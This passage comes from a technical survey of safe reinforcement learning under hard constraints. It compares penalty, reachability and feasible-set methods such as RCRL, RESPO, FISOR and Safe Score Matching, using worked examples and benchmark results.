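The penalty may have to be very large. Suppose a car can park and earn nothing, or take a road that earns 1 per step for 500 steps and ends in an unavoidable crash with a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the road's discounted reward is about 99, while the discounted cost of the crash is 0.0066. The car parks only if the penalty is above about 15,000. The split objective makes it park however far away the crash is, and the designer doesn't need to know how large the penalty would have to be.

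Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. They suggest choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, although that value is often impossible to compute.

So in a finite problem the split objective does not make any new behaviour achievable. It may make the behaviour easier to learn, because separate estimates of reward and violation can stay moderate in size and the designer has one fewer number to choose, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

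Yu and colleagues solve the split objective with a penalty. They do not know the feasible set $S_f$ before training, so they give every start a multiplier on its worst violation, capped at $\lambda_{\max}$. For an infeasible start the multiplier rises to the cap, and the start contributes its reward minus $\lambda_{\max}$ times its worst violation to the penalised objective. As the cap grows, the reward from infeasible starts matters less and less. They prove that, if the solutions are unique, the resulting policy approaches the solution of the split objective as the cap goes to infinity.

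In some problems, the hard constraint does achieve more than any finite penalty. In the earlier example, a driver at speed $a$ receives a reward of $\sqrt a$ and incurs a cost of $a$. No finite penalty could keep the driver still, because violations can be arbitrarily small. If any movement, however slow, had a cost of 1, a penalty above 1 would be enough.

Another exception concerns learning algorithms that add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random so that it keeps exploring. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that without the bonus, a large enough penalty has the same solutions as the hard constraint. With the bonus, a large enough penalty brings the policy as close to safety as the designer wants, but not all the way, because the policy gives every action a positive probability. For the car in A, with a bonus of weight 1 and a fine of $k$, the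 odds of going fast rather than slow are $e^{2-k}$ to 1. A fine of 10 reduces them to about 1 to 3,000, but no fine reduces them to zero.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, combine the entropy bonus with the split and rule out unsafe actions explicitly. Let $Q_h^*(s,a)$ be the worst violation after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the safest policy. Their target policy chooses actions with probabilities

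$$\pi(a|s) \propto \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big) & \text{if } s \in S_f \text{ and } Q_h^*(s,a) \le 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \in S_f \text{ and } Q_h^*(s,a) > 0, \\ \exp\big(-\beta'\, Q_h^*(s,a)\big) & \text{if } s \notin S_f, \end{cases}$$

where larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ make the choice less random. Inside the feasible set, an unsafe action has probability zero however much reward it promises. This exact guarantee assumes exact values of $Q_h^*$. Li and colleagues caution that a policy trained with learned estimates only approximates it.

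### Measuring harm outside the feasible set

The choice of harm measure makes no difference inside the feasible set. As Yang and colleagues point out, the measure matters there only for identifying which states are feasible, and every valid measure identifies the same ones. Outside the set, different measures can lead to very different behaviour.

Besides the cost value, Yang and colleagues describe the constraint decay function, which equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if there is no violation. The table compares it with the worst violation and the summed cost for five possible futures, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Lower numbers are better.

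| What happens | Worst violation | Summed cost | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach of size 1 now, then none | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A breach of size 1 at every step forever | 1 | 100.00 | 1 |
| One breach of size 3 now, then none | 3 | 3.00 | 1 |
| Four breaches of size 1, starting now, then none | 1 | 3.94 | 1 |
| No breach for 100 steps, then one of size 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The worst violation is the same for one breach of size 1 as for endless breaches of that size. Ganai and colleagues criticise this measure for that reason and because it gives a weak signal for learning. If a policy removes every violation except the largest, the value at all states before that violation stays the same, so the system gets no credit for the improvement. In the car example, if we treat each action's cost as the size of a violation, braking and then going fast has a worst violation of 2, the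 same as braking and then going slow. Only the constraint on starts from A keeps the car from going fast after a skid.

Summed cost separates these cases, but it is lower for one breach of size 3 than for four of size 1. That ranking may be wrong for a robot arm near a person, where four light touches could be harmless and one hard blow could break a bone. The designer can correct it by changing the cost, for example to the square of the violation, which gives the hard blow a cost of 9 and leaves the four touches at 3.94. For exposure to a harmful substance, where the total dose matters, the original ranking may be right.

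Discounting also means that minimising summed cost can favour a larger breach later over a smaller one now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a breach of size 2 after 100 steps counts for about 0.73, less than a breach of size 1 now. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it counts for about 1.81, so the preference depends on a discount factor that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

Minimising the constraint decay function delays the first violation as long as possible, but once a violation is under way the function equals 1 whatever the policy does. Minimising it would therefore not favour braking in a car that is already skidding. In the setting of Massiani and colleagues, where failure is permanent, a very large penalty also makes the system delay failure outside the viability kernel, where it can't prevent it.

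A designer can use one measure to find the feasible set and another to choose actions outside it. The worst violation is useful for finding the set because it tolerates small estimation errors, but that is no reason to prefer it as a measure of harm. RESPO learns the probability of a violation to identify the feasible states and uses summed cost to choose actions in the others.

### Returning to the feasible set

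Minimising the worst violation does not guarantee that the system leaves the infeasible region, even when it can. Suppose a robot is standing in shallow water, which counts as a violation of size 1 at every step. It can reach dry ground by taking one step through deeper water, a violation of size 3. Its worst violation is 1 if it stays and 3 if it leaves, so under the split objective of Yu and colleagues it stays in the water forever.

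With summed cost, staying costs $1/(1-\gamma)$ and leaving costs $1 + 3\gamma$, so the robot leaves if $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Below that, the discounted cost of standing in the water forever is less than the cost of one deep step.

Ganai and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic environments. If some policy can reach its feasible set from $s$ in finitely many steps, then for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1 the optimal policy under their objective also gets there, and does so at the lowest possible discounted cost. The proof compares the two options. Let $H_{\max}$ and $H_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest sizes of a violation. If the system can enter the feasible set in $n$ steps, the lowest cost of entering is at most

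$$H_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the system never enters, it keeps committing violations. Let $w$ be the longest gap between two of them. The cost is then at least

$$H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^w}{1-\gamma^w}.$$

Entering is certain to be cheaper if the first expression is smaller than the second, which means

$$\frac{H_{\max}}{H_{\min}} < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^w}{(1-\gamma^{n})(1-\gamma^w)}.$$

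The right-hand side grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the condition holds for every $\gamma$ above some threshold.

For the robot in the water, $H_{\max}/H_{\min} = 3$, $n = 2$ and $w = 1$, so the condition requires $\gamma$ above 0.85. This is stricter than the exact threshold of 2/3 because the proof assumes that every step on the way out has the largest possible cost. If the way out takes 10 steps, violations otherwise occur up to 20 steps apart, and the largest violation is five times the smallest, $\gamma$ must be slightly above 0.999. A common setting such as 0.99 may then be too low for the guarantee, although the system might still return.

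The proof that $w$ is finite needs one more condition, such as a finite number of states. Ganai and colleagues argue that a system that never enters the feasible set cannot go forever without a violation. This makes each gap between violations finite, but with infinitely many states the gaps could keep getting longer. With finitely many states, a deterministic stationary policy in a deterministic environment eventually repeats a cycle, so no gap can exceed the number of states.

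A system that minimises its worst violation may fail to return to feasible states even when the way out is easy. Suppose the robot is at the deepest point of a pool and the water gets shallower in every direction. The worst violation from there is the present depth, whether the robot walks out or stays. Both choices are equally good under this objective, so a deterministic policy may leave the robot where it is. The rule in feasible policy iteration breaks this tie by comparing the values of the next states, which are lower towards the edge.

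Under the target policy of Li and colleagues, the robot moves at random at the deepest point, because $Q_h^*$ is the same for every action there. In shallower water, stepping back down is less likely than staying or continuing outwards, so the robot drifts towards the edge. Li and colleagues say that the infeasible half is "not a recovery guarantee". They also regard the target policy as a target for one policy update with the value estimates held fixed, not as an exact division of the whole control problem into two.

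### When every state carries some risk

Random transitions can cause a problem by making the feasible set very small or empty, though they do not by themselves create a conflict between maximising reward in feasible states and minimising cost elsewhere. The set becomes empty, for example, when every action on the clear road might cause a skid. If the chance of a skid were one in a million for waiting and two in a million for going slow, the strict split would minimise cost everywhere. The car would wait, giving up a reward of 1 to avoid an extra one-in-a-million risk.

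RESPO avoids the yes-or-no test by using the probability $\phi^*(s)$ as a weight. For any policy, the probability of ever committing a violation satisfies

$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \max\Big\{\mathbb{1}\{h(s)>0\},\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The probability of violation is 1 if the current state is a violation, and otherwise the average of the probabilities at the next states. Since $\phi^*$ is this probability under a minimum-cost policy, a state with $\phi^* = 0.2$ gives a weight of 0.8 to reward and 0.2 to cost.

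These weights amount to a penalty. Dividing the bracket in the objective by $1-\phi^*(s)$ gives

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) - \frac{\phi^*(s)}{1-\phi^*(s)}\,V_c^{\pi}(s).$$

Maximising reward and minimising cost now compete within a single state, and the weight on cost depends on the probability of a violation, $\phi^*$. A unit of cost counts as much as 0.25 units of reward when $\phi^* = 0.2$, and as much as 9 units when $\phi^* = 0.9$. The derivation does not show that these weights reflect how bad a violation is. Doubling the size of every violation leaves $\phi^*$ and therefore the weight unchanged, but measuring the reward in pence instead of pounds makes cost count for a hundredth as much relative to reward.

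The price is also sensitive to how long the process runs. Suppose each step has an unavoidable risk of 0.001. Over 1,000 steps the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

so reward has a weight of 0.37. Over an endless run a violation is certain, and reward has no weight at all.

The training algorithm does not use this number. To make its estimate converge, RESPO learns a discounted version $p$, which moves towards $\max\{\mathbb{1}\{h(s)>0\},\, \gamma\,p(s')\}$ at each observed step. With a risk of 0.001 per step, a safe state's estimate settles at

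$$p = \gamma\big[0.001 + 0.999\,p\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.001\,\gamma}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 0.09, and for $\gamma = 0.999$ it is about 0.50. The weight on reward is therefore about 0.91 or 0.50, compared with zero for the undiscounted objective in an endless run. The estimate is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, which is the constraint decay function again, so it mostly reflects violations in the near future. This is probably more useful than a probability of 1 everywhere, but the discount factor changes the objective as well as making the estimate converge.

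The constraint is also a problem in the random case, where Ganai and colleagues require $V_c^{\pi}(s) = 0$ with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$. $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is already an average over all runs, so for a given state and policy it is either zero or not. The most sensible reading is that the total cost of a single run should be zero with that probability. Their algorithm instead puts a multiplier $\lambda$ on the average cost, so the total weight on cost is $\lambda + p/(1-p)$. If every state carries some risk, the average cost can never be zero, so the multiplier rises to its cap and acts as a fixed penalty.

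$\phi^*$ can also be misleading about how safe a state could be. Suppose a system must choose between a certain cost of 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10, which has an expected cost of 1. The minimum-cost policy takes the certain cost, so $\phi^* = 1$ and reward has no weight, even though the other choice avoids any violation nine times out of ten. If the certain cost were exactly 1, both choices would have the lowest expected cost, and $\phi^*$ could be either 1 or 0.1. Ganai and colleagues note that the safest policy may not be unique but do not say which one to use.

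A designer can keep a yes-or-no test by accepting a small probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows the learned policy to act only where a backup controller can recover with high probability. If the system starts in a region that the backup controller can keep safe, the probability of failure over the whole run is at most the sum of the tolerances set for each step. For a total of 0.05 over 1,000 steps, the average tolerance is 0.00005. If each step has an unavoidable risk of 0.001, the tolerances over the same run add up to at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

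A tolerance works like a positive cost limit, so combining it with the split between feasible and infeasible states can bring back the conflict between starting states. When a feasible start and an infeasible start lead into the same states, the policy may be able to take some risk there for more reward if it began from the feasible start, but should keep risk as low as possible if it began from the infeasible one.

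### Giving reward no weight in infeasible states

Yu and colleagues call it "meaningless" to optimise reward from infeasible states, and Zheng and colleagues agree, because a violation will happen there anyway. That makes the hard constraint pointless, but it doesn't justify ignoring the reward, which may be just as valuable as before. If carrying on through the skid cost 2.01 instead of 5 and earned a reward of 1,000 instead of 4, the split objective would still make the car brake, to save 0.01 in cost.

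A better defence is that the designer has already ruled out trading violations for reward in feasible states, and the split applies the same priority in infeasible ones. Giving reward any weight there would require an exchange rate between reward and cost, which hard constraints are supposed to avoid. The defence is reasonable when every additional violation is serious, as with injuries. It is less convincing for a delivery robot that cannot avoid brushing against a hedge. The designer may have forbidden all contact because it was normally easy to avoid, without meaning that the slightest extra contact matters more than the delivery.

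The loss of reward is often temporary. A stationary policy chooses actions based on the current state, so it returns to maximising reward once the system is back in the feasible set. The car earns nothing while braking in the skid, but then goes slow and earns 1. In Zheng and colleagues' illustrative navigation task, agents that start in infeasible regions leave them and then head for the goal along safe paths. The loss lasts only where return is impossible or would not reduce the measured harm.

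Using reward to choose among minimum-cost actions does not make the policy less safe. With summed cost, it also keeps the policy independent of the starting distribution, because the choice is again an ordinary problem with a single reward.

The car needs memory again if the designer allows even a little extra cost. Suppose the designer keeps the hard constraint from A but lets the car exceed the minimum cost from B by 1. A car that starts in B should then brake and go fast, earning 3 at a cost of 3, but a car that starts in A must go slow. Both pass through A, so the right action there depends on where the car started.

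## Learning methods and what their experiments show

To maximise reward in feasible states and minimise cost elsewhere, a system must identify which states are feasible. If it learns by trial and error, it can do this only by trying policies, and a poor policy can exceed the cost limit from a feasible state, making that state look infeasible. Most methods therefore learn the feasible set and the policy together, although a method that learns from recorded data can estimate the set first.

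### A multiplier for each state

Yu and colleagues do not sort the states in advance. Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), solves a surrogate problem in which the feasible set does not appear:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{0 \le \lambda(s) \le \lambda_{\max}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[-V_r^{\pi}(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^{\pi}(s)\Big].$$

As in Feasible Actor-Critic, the multiplier falls to zero in states from which the policy avoids all violations with some margin, and it rises in states from which no policy can avoid them. Here, however, it stops rising when it reaches a cap.

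RCRL trains four neural networks, one each for the reward value, the worst-violation value, the policy and the multiplier. The worst-violation network learns from the discounted recursion, but uses the current policy's next action instead of the safest one. It therefore estimates which states the current policy keeps safe, and this set can grow as the policy improves. The two value networks learn fastest, followed by the policy and then the multiplier, so the policy has time to adapt before the multiplier changes much.

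Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a point around a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. Perfect tracking would have broken these limits. All the methods they compared used the same underlying learning algorithm. A single multiplier on summed cost and a fixed penalty both led to higher returns but frequent violations. With a control barrier function, the quadrotor stayed within the limits but flew horizontally, because the function classified every height as infeasible whenever the quadrotor was climbing or descending at speed 1. RCRL learned to follow the circle closely while staying within the limits.

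The RCRL experiments also used Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of test environments, where simulated robots must reach a goal while sensing obstacles with lidar. At the end of training, RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the other constrained methods. Earlier in training, it had more violations because it explored up to the boundary of the feasible set.

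### Four learning speeds

In RCRL, the multiplier both identifies infeasible states and enforces the constraint. RESPO, the framework of Ganai and colleagues, gives these jobs to separate quantities. The discounted probability of a violation, $p(s)$, sorts the states, and a single multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the constraint:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[(1-p(s))\big(-V_r^{\pi}(s) + \lambda V_c^{\pi}(s)\big) + p(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s)\Big].$$

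Each update raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the estimated cost multiplied by $1-p(s)$, so a state with $p(s) = 1$ does not raise it. This addresses a problem from the car example, where the unavoidable cost of skids kept raising a shared multiplier until the car also drove slowly on clear roads. Once RESPO has learned that a violation is certain from the skid, the skid no longer affects the multiplier.

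The value networks start with a learning rate of 0.001, the policy with 0.0003, the estimate $p$ with 0.0001 and the multiplier with 0.00005. Ganai and colleagues explain the order of these rates by the effects of errors in $p$.

Suppose $p$ is low in an infeasible state. The system pursues reward there and violates the constraint, which raises $p$. If the multiplier were updated faster than $p$, the costs of such states would inflate the multiplier before $p$ had risen enough to identify them as infeasible.

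If $p$ is close to 1 in a feasible state, the system mostly minimises cost there. Since some policy avoids every violation from that state, a policy that has learned to minimise cost avoids them too, and $p$ falls. But $p$ has to learn more slowly than the policy, or it would record the violations of a policy that had not yet learned to avoid them. The value networks have to learn fastest, because the policy needs value estimates that match its current behaviour.

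When Ganai and colleagues raised or lowered the learning rate of $p$ tenfold, the reward fell by about half, while violations mostly stayed the same. A hundredfold change in either direction left almost no reward. If $p$ learned too fast, it described the current policy instead of the safest one, and if it learned too slowly, the multiplier became very large before $p$ had converged.

### RESPO against earlier methods

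Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, training each method five times per task. The comparison included RCRL, Feasible Actor-Critic, CRPO and PPO with one multiplier. The results were as follows:

- In PointButton, a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to press a series of buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but committed over three times as many violations.
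- In CarGoal, also from Safety Gym, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods, though with some violations.
- In DroneCircle, where random noise disturbed the drone's movements, PPO with one multiplier earned the most reward. Its cost settled near its permitted limit, while RESPO's was almost zero.
- In BallRun, which has a speed limit, RESPO had one of the highest rewards and almost no violations. RCRL combined high reward with many violations.
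- In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot must run forwards, RESPO had the highest reward of the safe methods and no violations.
- In Reacher, which involves a robot arm, RESPO had the second-fewest violations and a reasonable reward.

RESPO therefore balanced reward and safety better on these tasks, but it did not eliminate violations in all of them. The comparison also put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Ganai and colleagues set the cost limit of Feasible Actor-Critic to zero, although its designers intended a positive limit. They define $h$ as zero in every safe state, which removes the margin that $V_h$ normally has inside the feasible set. RCRL also assumes a deterministic environment. This may partly explain why it performed much worse here than in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

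In one of two further experiments that test the parts of RESPO separately, Ganai and colleagues removed $p$ and gave PPO a single multiplier with a cost limit of zero. Violations were low, but the reward was also close to zero, as expected when the multiplier can rise but never fall.

The other experiment kept $p$ but replaced summed cost with the worst violation. The reward was reasonably high, but so were the costs. This supports the paper's claim that the worst violation is a weak signal for learning.

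The same weakness appeared when Ganai and colleagues applied RCRL and RESPO to the point that moves along a line, starting from states that were safe but infeasible. RESPO brought the point back into the feasible set, while RCRL did not. They had set the cost to 1 for any violation, however large, so the worst violation was the same for almost every infeasible state. If $h$ had measured how far the point was over the limit, RCRL would at least have been trained to reduce that distance.

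RESPO can also rank constraints. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel. Avoiding the walls came first, and keeping the drones at least 0.5 metres apart came second. They were also supposed to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication, but this was only a soft limit. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two hard constraints, and "soft" for the communication limit, the system minimised

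$$(1-p_1)\Big[\lambda_1 V_1 + (1-p_2)\big(-V_r + \lambda_2 V_2 + \lambda_{\text{soft}}(V_{\text{soft}} - d)\big) + p_2 V_2\Big] + p_1 V_1.$$

If hitting a wall is unavoidable ($p_1 = 1$), only the first constraint counts. If only the separation constraint is unattainable ($p_2 = 1$), the system still avoids the walls and otherwise tries to keep the drones apart. With this objective, the drones reached their goals without hitting the walls but occasionally came too close to each other. With the other methods they hit the walls, though those methods had no built-in way to rank the constraints.

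### Learning from recorded data in three stages

Zheng and colleagues attribute RCRL's unstable training to its networks depending on one another while they are all changing. Their method, FISOR, learns only from recorded data and trains in three stages that do not depend on the policy being learned.

The first stage estimates the feasible set. The safety Bellman equation takes the lowest worst-violation value over all actions, but the data contain only some actions. A network's estimate for an unrecorded action may be far too low, and taking the minimum would select exactly such errors. FISOR therefore fits $V_h(s)$ to the values of recorded actions with an asymmetric loss, which Zheng and colleagues call reversed expectile regression:

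$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u > 0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

With their setting of $\tau = 0.9$, an action whose value is below the current estimate counts nine times as much as one above it. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a value of $-2$ and half have a value of 4. Their average is 1, which would wrongly classify the state as infeasible. The asymmetric loss gives an estimate of $-1.4$, close to the true minimum of $-2$, so the state is classified as feasible.

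The second stage estimates how much reward each recorded action can lead to. It uses the same kind of loss in the opposite direction, so that $V_r(s)$ is close to the highest value among the recorded actions. An action's reward advantage is $A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)$, and its safety advantage is $A_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$.

The third stage imitates the recorded actions, with weights that favour the good ones:

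$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0, \\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. During training, FISOR adds noise to recorded actions and teaches the network to predict that noise, multiplying each error by $w(s,a)$. In use, the model proposes 16 actions and FISOR takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. This final choice ignores reward even in feasible states. Zheng and colleagues found that proposing more actions makes the policy more cautious.

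Separating the stages makes training more stable but can reduce the reward. The second stage values an action as if the system could later take any recorded action, including unsafe ones. Suppose a robot can safely go left or right. On the left, an unsafe shortcut earns a reward of 10 and the only safe action earns nothing. On the right, a safe delivery earns 5. If the data include the shortcut, the second stage values left at about 10 and right at 5. The robot goes left, where the third stage gives the shortcut a weight of zero, so it stays safe but earns nothing, whereas the best safe policy would go right and earn 5.

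### Results on 26 sets of data

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning. Its 26 tasks include navigation among hazards, running under a speed limit and driving in traffic. The benchmark scales rewards so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest. It divides costs by a limit, so a policy meets the limit if its scaled cost is at most 1. The limit was 10 per episode for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others.

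The table gives the average reward and cost in each group, in that order, followed by the number of tasks on which each method met the limit. The results come from three training runs per task with 20 test episodes each.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 |
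| CPQ | 0.02, 10.58 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 | 13 |
| CDT | 0.50, 4.31 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 | 8 |
| TREBI | 0.28, 1.36 | 0.56, 2.45 | 0.13, 3.18 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29, 5.94 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.38, 11.38 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 | 0 |
| Plain imitation | 0.35, 6.05 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 | 0 |

FISOR was the only method to meet the limit on every task, and it used the same settings throughout. The other methods are difficult to tune. When Zheng and colleagues varied these methods' cost limits on three tasks, a stricter limit sometimes led to a higher final cost.

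On 20 of the 26 tasks, FISOR also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. But on seven of these no other method met the limit, and on another nine, the driving tasks, its main competitor was CPQ, whose rewards were below the lowest return in the data. When another method met the limit on a running task, its reward was often higher than FISOR's. In DroneRun, for example, CDT had a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.30, compared with 0.30 and 0.55 for FISOR. On two tasks, FISOR's reward was slightly below the lowest return in the data.

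FISOR is designed to satisfy a hard constraint, which is stricter than keeping average cost within the limit. Its average cost was above zero on 19 tasks, and in CarPush2 it was 0.89 of the limit, or almost 9 per episode. The table therefore shows that FISOR can keep average cost low, but not that it avoids all violations from feasible states.

To test the first stage, Zheng and colleagues replaced the worst-violation value with the cost value on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, which they attribute to estimation errors that made a large part of the state space look infeasible. The more cautious boundary did not make the policy safer overall. The average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12, mainly because two tasks went over the limit.

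They tested the third stage on the six navigation tasks. The table shows the scaled costs.

| Task | FISOR | Single-peaked policy | No training in infeasible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 4.45 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 2.82 | 5.46 |

The right-hand column comes from setting the weights to zero in infeasible states. The policy then learns nothing about what to do there, so the high costs show that it needs some training in these states, but not that minimising the worst violation is better than another method, such as plain imitation.

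There is a reason to doubt that it made much difference once a violation had begun. DSRL provides only a cost signal, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to $-1$ in every safe state and to 25 in every violation. During a violation, the worst-violation value is already 25 whatever the system does next. With exact values, every recorded action therefore gets the same weight, and FISOR simply imitates the data. In a safe but infeasible state with a violation $t$ steps away, the discounted value is

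$$V_h = -1 + 26\,\gamma^t,$$

so minimising it postpones the violation as long as possible. On this benchmark, the worst-violation value therefore works like the constraint decay function, with no measure of how severe a violation is.

### Safe actions on both sides of an obstacle

The higher costs of the single-peaked policy show that the way a policy represents its choices affects its costs. Many methods, including RCRL, use a policy that outputs either one action or a bell-shaped distribution around one action. A robot facing an obstacle may be able to pass safely on the left or the right. If its policy averages these two actions, the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

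Li and colleagues argue that the split objective makes this problem worse, because the safe actions in a state may form separate groups. FISOR had already used a diffusion model for this reason, but it learned from fixed data. Safe Score Matching, the 2026 method from Li and colleagues, trains a diffusion model while the system collects new experience.

The method trains the model on the score of the target policy, which is the direction in which a small change to the action increases its probability the most. For exact values, the score is

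$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a|s) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\nabla_a Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) & \text{if } s \in S_f \text{ and } Q_h^*(s,a) < 0, \\ -\beta'\,\nabla_a Q_h^*(s,a) & \text{if } s \notin S_f. \end{cases}$$

The model shifts actions towards higher reward in feasible states and towards a smaller worst violation in infeasible ones. Because the network learns the directions of these shifts itself, the method avoids computing gradients through all the noise-removal steps, which would take a lot of computation and be unstable.

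Unlike FISOR, it uses the reward value $Q_r^{\pi}$ of the current policy. In the example with the shortcut, this value falls on the left once the policy stops taking the shortcut, so the robot can learn to go right.

Just inside the boundary of the set of safe actions, the score depends only on reward, so it points towards an unsafe action just outside if that action would earn more. The target policy gives that action a probability of zero, but the gradient inside the set does not reflect this. A method therefore needs some other way to keep the model from crossing the boundary.

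Li and colleagues tested the method on three flight tasks: a quadrotor following a path, a quadrotor holding its position in three dimensions, and an F-16 that had to stabilise while avoiding unsafe states. They report that it performed best or nearly best on all three. It also had low false-safe rates, meaning that it rarely classified unsafe states as safe. The comparison method with a Lagrange multiplier was less safe, and the earlier reachability methods tended to be more cautious.

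On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit, Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost of all the methods and a competitive reward. In another example, a quadrotor starting from almost the same place sometimes passed left of the obstacles and sometimes right of them, so the policy had kept both routes.

These results suggest that some of the caution of earlier reachability methods came from their policies rather than the hard constraint. The results can't be compared directly with FISOR's scores, because FISOR could not collect new data.

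### Two errors at the boundary

A learned boundary can be wrong in either direction. In the coarse braking task, where a car can keep its speed or reduce it by one at each step, a car at speed 3 needs a distance of at least 3 to avoid a crash.

If the system wrongly treats speed 3 at distance 2 as feasible, a car at speed 3 and distance 5 may keep its speed to gain reward. It then reaches distance 2, where it can no longer avoid a crash, although braking one step earlier would have prevented it. This error therefore causes violations from feasible states.

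Suppose instead that the system wrongly treats speed 3 at distance 3 as infeasible. A car at speed 3 and distance 6 then brakes immediately, although it could have waited one more step. It still reaches the obstacle without crashing, but in four steps instead of three. The loss can be greater elsewhere. If the only way to a goal leads through a narrow doorway that the system wrongly considers infeasible, it loses all the reward on the other side.

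Zheng and colleagues accept a feasible set that is too small because the resulting policies are safer. Several choices in their method shrink the set, such as training two networks for $Q_h$ and using the higher estimate. A smaller $\tau$ in the asymmetric loss also shrinks it, because $V_h$ is then closer to the average over recorded actions than to the minimum.

The loss can also make a feasible state look infeasible if safe actions are rare in the data. In the example with values of $-2$ and 4, the estimate is $-1.4$ if half the recorded actions are safe, but about 2.1 if only one in twenty is. The state looks feasible only if the estimate is negative, which requires more than about 18% of the recorded actions to be safe.

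Discounting has the opposite effect, because it makes distant violations look harmless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a violation value of 25, as in FISOR, an infeasible state looks feasible if the violation is more than 324 steps away. With a violation value of 1, this happens beyond 68 steps.

However, the higher value also makes the asymmetric loss more cautious. Consider a safe state where some recorded actions lead directly to a violation and the rest are safe. If violations have a value of 1, the state looks feasible when at least about 10% of the recorded actions are safe, but a value of 25 raises that threshold to about 73%. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average of the learned $V_h$ was close to zero, and a designer can check that average without running the policy. But changing the value affects both errors, so a designer who raises it to prevent violations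 may give up reward in states where the data contain few safe actions.

A safety margin is easier to interpret when $h$ is graded, such as distance to an obstacle. Suppose every estimate of $V_h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, and the system accepts a state as feasible only when its estimate is at most $-\varepsilon$. It then never accepts an infeasible state, and the only feasible states it may reject are those with a true value above $-2\varepsilon$. In the original braking task, with estimates accurate to one metre, the car would lose at most two metres of usable distance. On DSRL, $V_h$ is $-1$ in every feasible state, however far it is from danger, so an error slightly larger than 1 can misclassify any of them.

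A system that keeps collecting experience, as RESPO does, can correct both errors, but doing so may require real violations. With fixed data, a state misclassified as safe can be corrected only if the data contain crashes that follow from such states. If the data contained no violations, $h$ would be $-1$ in every recorded state, and FISOR would classify them all as feasible.

### What the proofs cover

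Yu and colleagues prove that RCRL's policy converges with probability one to a local optimum of the split objective. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, so a very different policy may still earn more reward. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length and smooth networks. It also assumes that the policy network can represent a policy that avoids violations from every feasible start. Such a policy always exists under the other assumptions, but the network may not be able to represent it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be too strict for practical problems.

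Ganai and colleagues prove a similar result for RESPO, which also allows random transitions. Their proof requires each of the four learning rates to become negligible compared with the next faster one. In their experiments, all four rates fall linearly to zero, and the ratios of neighbouring rates stay between 2 and about 3.3. The rates therefore keep the required order, but their ratios don't keep growing as the proof requires.

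The estimate $p$ is only certain to approach the value for the safest policy as the multiplier's cap grows. Ganai and colleagues give a cap that is large enough to make any reduction in cost more important than reward:

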